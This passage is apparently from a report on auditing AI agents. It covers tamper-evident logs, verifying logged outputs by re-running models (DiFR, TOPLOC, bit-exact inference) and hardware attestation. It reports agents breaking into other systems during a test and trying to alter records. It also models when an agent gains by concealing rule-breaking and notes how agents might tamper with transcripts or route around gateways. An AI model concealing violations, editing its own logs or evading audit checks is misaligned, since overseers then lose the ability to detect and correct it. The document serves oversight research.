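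The Flight Recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues give sensible reasons: reasoning differs between models, can contain private or commercially sensitive material, and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging it. But METR relied on the agents' reasoning to learn their motives. An investigator with only a flight recorder would have had to guess those motives from the agents' commands.

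### The Agent Audit Trail draft and records of human decisions

The Flight Recorder is one design, but auditing would be easier if every company used the same format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF and revised in August, proposes such a format. The word "standard" in its subtitle is premature, because the IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and no IETF group had adopted it. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

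Each record names the agent, the time, the kind of action and the outcome, and contains the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. A session should end with a closing record that contains the number of entries and a hash of the whole session, which Sharif recommends storing in a separate system. If someone cut off the end of the log, the missing closing record would look suspicious. A crash could also leave the closing record missing, so under the format, monitoring systems should mark any session without one as a failure.

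The August revision adds a field for when the record was written. Refusals must now have a record from before the action, because a company that logs a refusal only afterward cannot prove that its safety check stopped anything. In high-risk systems, any action that changes outside data, such as deleting customer information, must also be recorded beforehand. A record made in advance is also less likely to be lost if the agent crashes halfway through the deletion.

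However, the draft assumes by default that the agent writes its own records. In the March version, the agent also signs them with its own key. The August version lets a gateway or outside observer write them instead and requires the record to identify that component. A company buying a product advertised as following this format should therefore ask which component writes the log.

The August version also still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, despite the July postponement.

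Even a perfect transcript of the deletion would not show why the agent had permission to delete customers. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that the audit trail include decisions such as granting that permission. Their framework runs from a company's choice or training of a model through testing, release and use. It records approvals and exceptions alongside technical changes, with the reasons for them.

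One of their examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, which instructions and settings it had, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, software tools and email threads.

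Ojewale and colleagues provide a small open-source library that sends these events to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The reliability of human approvals in such a store still depends on the people who enter them.

### Privacy, deletion and false alarms

An agent's transcript may contain medical details, passwords or customers' messages, so a full copy kept for auditors would be a target for thieves. The March version of the Agent Audit Trail therefore forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores their hashes instead. A company that wants to keep the originals has to store them in a separate, protected system.

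Hashes hide long, unpredictable text well, but short text can be guessed. If a log entry contains the hash of a patient's name, an employee can hash every name on the hospital's patient list and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the name before hashing prevents this, though someone must then keep the number for the auditor.

The Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over just those three keys. This keeps the other events private only as long as the company decides what to disclose. If a court orders it to surrender the key for a whole batch, the court can read everything in that batch.

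Deletion is more awkward because European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but removing an entry breaks the hash chain. Sharif's solution in the March version is to replace the deleted entry with a tombstone, a record that gives the reason for deletion and keeps the old hash so that a checker can accept the break.

Suppose a customer asks the company to erase her data and entry 3 contains her name. The company replaces the entry with a tombstone, which shows an auditor that an entry used to be there. But someone could also replace entry 4 and give the same reason. The March version keeps the old signature on the tombstone and does not require a new one, so the auditor cannot tell who authorised the deletion. A signed request for each deletion, stored elsewhere, would make tombstones harder to abuse.

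If the contents are encrypted, the company can destroy the key instead, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. In the Flight Recorder, the keys for single events are derived from a key for the whole batch, so an event's text can still be recovered after its own key is destroyed if the batch key exists. The company has to destroy or replace the key material for the batch and keep the other 99 events readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European law in every case.

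The hashes need little storage. Going by the Flight Recorder's measurements, 100,000 events would take about 51 megabytes, compared with 27 for the plain log. Storing the full contents can take far more space, because a single tool result may be a long document. A company that keeps only hashes saves that space but may be unable to show an investigator what its agent read.

False alarms could be a bigger nuisance in daily use. A hash depends on the exact bytes, so a harmless difference in format looks like tampering. If new software reads entry 4 and saves 4000 as 4000.0, or lists the fields in another order, the hash changes even though the meaning is the same. Sharif requires one fixed way of writing each record before hashing. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a stricter binary format because they consider text formats too prone to such differences. In both cases, the safest approach is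 to keep the original bytes and give newer software a copy.

Crashes and faulty disks also break chains. Under the March draft, a checker is to flag any trail with a mismatched hash as tampered with, although the draft elsewhere lists crashes and storage faults among the causes. In high-risk systems, every break must also produce an alert within an hour. If a company runs a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 crashes in a way that breaks the chain, its staff will receive 100 alerts daily. They will soon stop reading them carefully, and could then miss a deliberate break.

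### When audits deter an agent that can hide evidence

These costs are easier to justify if a protected log also discourages misconduct. Gans and Holden (2026) study this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* An agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. The company decides how often to audit and how large the penalty is. The agent knows the odds and picks whatever scores best under the objective it was given.

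The traditional economic theory of crime holds that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If the penalty is large enough, inspections can be rare. Fines on people are limited because nobody can pay more than their wealth. A company that writes an agent's training objective can set the penalty as high as it likes, but it can only punish violations it has evidence of.

Suppose an agent gets 0 points for following the rules and 10 for breaking them. If it hides the evidence, it loses 3 points, and an audit has a one-in-ten chance of finding anything.

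| Audit rate | Penalty | Score if it breaks the rules openly | Score if it hides the evidence | Best choice for the agent | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 3 − 0.2 = 6.8 | Break the rules openly | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | Hide the evidence | 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 3 − 10 = −3 | Follow the rules | None needed |
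| 50%, but hiding always works | 200 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Hide the evidence | 0% |

In the second row, the company audits five times as often as in the first but catches the agent half as often. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen because stronger auditing gives the agent more reason to conceal evidence. In the third row, a larger penalty deters the agent because some evidence survives. In the last row, no evidence survives, so the agent will break the rules no matter how large the penalty is or how often the company audits.

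Their general result is that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the company must be able to impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If an agent would still benefit from cheating after the effort of erasing the evidence, the company has to change something else, such as making concealment harder or making cheating less rewarding by giving agents credit for stopping when they cannot solve a task.

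Tamper-evident logs bear on the first condition. The model depends on how much of its own resources the agent must use for concealment, and Gans and Holden point out that an agent using the company's computers may use none. An agent with write access to its transcript could change an entry with almost no effort. A gateway it cannot reach, with checkpoints held elsewhere, removes that option, although the agent may look for a way around the gateway instead.

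*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of the Hugging Face break-in. The more strongly agents believe a check exists, the stronger their incentive to tamper with its evidence. OpenAI's test had no such check, but if the company added one without keeping the record where the agents couldn't alter it, they might begin to benefit from tampering. The paper recommends honeytokens instead, which are pieces of false information, such as fake passwords, that trigger an alarm when used. An agent that suspects they exist has reason to be careful, and it cannot avoid detection just by editing a transcript.

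Gans and Holden conclude that the main record of the July break-in survived the attempts they know of to alter it. They blame the penalty and the timing for what happened, rather than the evidence. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and they would lose nothing by being disqualified from a task they could not solve. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, so it was worth breaking into other systems to learn about it.

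The weakest assumption is that the penalty works as written. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty might not change which actions an agent prefers. A company can set the penalty at −200 in the training objective, but the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating caught during training.

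## Checking logged outputs by running the model again

An auditor can check a logged output by giving the model the same input again and comparing its answer with the one in the log. Camera footage can't be checked this way because the original scene can't be filmed again. Rerunning the model can expose some falsehoods that tamper-evident storage cannot. For example, if the harness inserted a sentence that the model never produced while writing the log, the model is unlikely to produce that sentence in the rerun.

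### What a re-run requires

A language model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it then picks one, partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. To repeat a run, an auditor needs the seed, the settings that control how the software picks tokens, the full input, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training.

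The full input includes much more than the user's request. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research system that records the standing instructions, the complete context before each call to the model, the exact request sent to the provider, and every tool definition. An auditor with only the visible conversation would have to guess the rest. TRACE also records both the model name the researcher asked for and the name the provider reports, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. A hash of the weights would identify the model more reliably.

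The weights are usually the hardest part to get. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but only the company that owns a closed model can re-run it or let others do so. METR's investigators could not re-run the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds that to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

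The chips that run language models add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order in which they add them depends on the type of chip, the software, and the number of requests the server processes together, called the batch size. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that identical requests get different answers mainly because traffic, and therefore batch size, changes. A fixed seed doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice between tokens, but the tokens' scores can depend on which other requests are in the batch.

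The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once the model picks a different token, everything after it builds on different text, and the two answers diverge. In one test, a large model answered the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, in which reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem.

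An auditor can avoid this drift by giving the model the logged answer as well as the input. The auditor then checks, at each position, whether the model produces the next logged token from the input and the logged text before it. A single mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the positions at once.

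### An illustrative example

Suppose honest re-runs disagree with the log on 2% of tokens, and an auditor checks a passage of 200 tokens.

| What happened to the passage | Expected mismatches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| Someone changed one word | About 5 |
| Someone replaced it with text that disagrees on half the tokens | About 100 |

If the mismatches are independent, fewer than 1% of unaltered passages will have ten or more. An auditor who investigates every passage with at least ten mismatches would easily catch the replaced passage but would almost always miss the changed word. In the customer database example, that change could be from 4,000 to 40.

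Real replacements can be harder to spot than the one in the table, because much of any text is predictable. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. Honest re-runs on various hardware and software matched 95% to 100% of tokens. When the same model had written the text with a different seed, 76% to 85% still matched. At those rates, a 200-token passage would have 30 to 48 mismatches, well above the ten or fewer expected from an honest re-run.

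### DiFR

Counting mismatches treats a near-tie and an absurd word alike. DiFR also measures how far the logged token was from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen. Many systems pick a token by adding a random number from the seed to each score and taking the highest total. The auditor can generate the same random numbers and calculate the totals again, as in this made-up case:

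| Possible next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| banana | −6.0 | 0.2 | −5.8 |

The model should choose "4,000". If the log has "4,000", the difference is 0. If it has "40", the difference is 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3, and if it has "banana", the difference is 8.4. DiFR limits the effect of extreme values and averages the differences over many tokens.

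A difference of 0.3 is weak evidence of tampering. In one of the honest set-ups for the largest model that Karvonen and colleagues tested, more than 1% of tokens differed by more than that. For the two smaller models, roughly 0.1% did. "Banana" would stand out much more, but large differences also occur in honest outputs. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that a closely related method gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the most suspicious score possible, or about 1,000 false alarms in a transcript of a million tokens.

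DiFR works best for lasting differences, such as a provider secretly running a cheaper, compressed version of a model. With 300 tokens from the largest model, a heavily compressed version scored as more suspicious than the honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. DiFR had trouble detecting a slight increase in randomness. It missed the increase on the largest model, even with 10,000 tokens, when the auditor had to allow for different hardware, but detected it with a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched.

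The provider needs to store only the text, the settings and the seed, and the auditor needs only one pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that offered the same open-weight model to the public, with the randomness turned off so that no seed was needed. Two companies' results were consistent with the versions they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of those used an older conversation format with older standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor with the wrong instructions could likewise mistake an accurate log for a false one.

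### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of words. While the model writes, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them less than small ones. The auditor later runs the model on the logged text and checks whether the new numbers are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

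In the main tests, a fingerprint failed if more than 38 of its 128 numbers differed in rough size, or if the finer differences were too large. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches in rough size. Runs with instructions secretly added to the input, such as a short one to praise tacos, produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests or when the researchers switched models. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes to the instructions or the weights would be much harder to detect.

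Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262 kilobytes for the full set of numbers. On a model with 13 billion parameters, making the fingerprints added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to train a model with the help of untrusted computers around the world. Checking could be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The project could also check a random sample, because the computers' owners did not know which answers it would choose.

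Karvonen and colleagues point out a weakness in using TOPLOC for an audit trail. A matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, so a provider could pass the check with text from elsewhere. The fingerprint is more useful if the provider makes it during the run and someone else keeps the transcript. Then, if the harness later replaced a paragraph, the new text would probably not match the provider's fingerprint.

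### Repeating a run exactly

An auditor who could reproduce the calculation bit for bit would not have to allow for noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this is often possible with ordinary software, because most of the apparent randomness has a cause that the provider can record. Besides the weights and input, the auditor needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, how the provider divided the model between chips, and the batch size at each step, which adds only one number per step to the log.

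When Cankaya kept these conditions the same, repeated runs were identical, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. He also built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates four types of Nvidia chip. It exactly reproduced the intermediate results of a small model's main components, so an auditor may not need the provider's hardware. The program does not yet handle the design that most leading models use, although Cankaya expects it could.

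If rerunning the model reproduced its outputs exactly, the auditor would not have to allow for a few differences, so changing 4,000 to 40 in a logged output would produce a clear mismatch. The auditor would still need a correct record of the seed and every other condition of the original run.

A provider can also use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. An early version slowed the main calculations by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* extends the idea to different types of chip.

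Nobody has to re-run everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and an auditor checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Based on Cankaya's estimates, checking that many each day would keep at least 30 server processors busy, even without specialised chips. If only one record in a million is false, the same check has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore good for discovering habitual misreporting, but an investigator looking into one incident should re-run the transcripts from that incident.

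Cryptographic proofs could let a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without the auditor repeating it, and some kinds can keep the weights secret. They have been too slow for everyday use. With one earlier method, the preparation alone would take about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only some steps, and has handled models with up to 70 billion parameters. In its largest example, the auditor always checks two steps and picks three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is false, the auditor has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of picking it, so this method too is better at catching repeated cheating than a single instance.

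### What a successful re-run leaves open

A match shows that the model would produce the logged output from the logged input, but not that the input was true. A tool result given to a model can be false, just as a scene filmed by a camera can be staged. If a testing tool wrongly reports that all tests passed, the model may tell the user that the code works, and it will do so again when the auditor repeats the run.

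An auditor usually cannot check a logged tool result by repeating the tool call. The database may have changed since then, and repeating a command to delete customers or send an email would have real effects. The auditor instead needs a separate record made at the time, much as a building's owner might compare camera footage with data from a Wi-Fi sensor.

A re-run can still reveal some false tool results. Suppose the database returned 4,000 names to the model, but the harness logged only 40. The model's next command, to delete 4,000 customers, would make little sense after a list of 40, so a re-run from the log would probably produce a different command. The same reasoning applies to the other cases in the table.

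| What happened | Would a re-run reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The harness replaced a long reply from the model | Very probably |
| The harness changed one number in a reply | Reliably only with exact repetition |
| The harness left out a message that the model had read | Probably, if the message affected later replies |
| The harness gave the model one tool result and logged another | Probably, if the difference affected later replies |
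| The tool gave the model a false result | No |
| The company never logged the run | No |
| The company ran the model several times and logged only the answer it liked | No |

Re-running the model depends on a sound log and cannot replace one. Rinberg and colleagues propose that AI companies set up an isolated server to re-run a random sample of logged answers. They assume that the log is complete, correct and tamper-evident, and that nobody can predict which answers the server will check or manipulate the seeds. The log also has to contain what the user received. If a company sent a user one answer but logged a different one that the model would have given, the re-run would match the log and the check would miss the substitution.

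### Attestation

An outsider without access to the weights may still be able to check which software a company was running, using the kind of attestation that Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested for the gateway. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, meant to keep programs and data safe even from the computer's owner. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key kept in the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the result as a signed attestation that the hardware ran the code the customer wanted.

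Hardware attestation could make re-running possible for closed models. Rinberg and colleagues suggest it as one way to make their verification server trustworthy. A company could re-run a transcript on that server and give a regulator the result, along with a signed statement that the server had used the agreed checking program. If the statement also covered a hash of the weights, the regulator could confirm which model the company had used without receiving the weights.

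Hardware attestation verifies the software, but not the information the software receives. An attested harness would record a false tool result, just as Nikon's genuine software signed a picture the camera had not taken.

Nvidia already offers attestation for the chips that run AI models, as part of what it calls confidential computing. According to SecurityWeek, this relies on protected virtual machines provided by Intel and AMD processors. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that such hardware is meant to keep data private and calculations correct on servers the customer does not control. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on current Intel and AMD hardware, along with Nvidia's attestation.

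Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for not planning any countermeasures. A brief search found no public response from Nvidia.

Their position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, and attestation should still help against an AI agent that can reach a server only through software. But an auditor may need protection from the company that owns the server, whose staff can open the machine whenever they like. The auditor could ask for a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, like those around the IAEA's cameras, or have the verification server kept in a building the company does not control.
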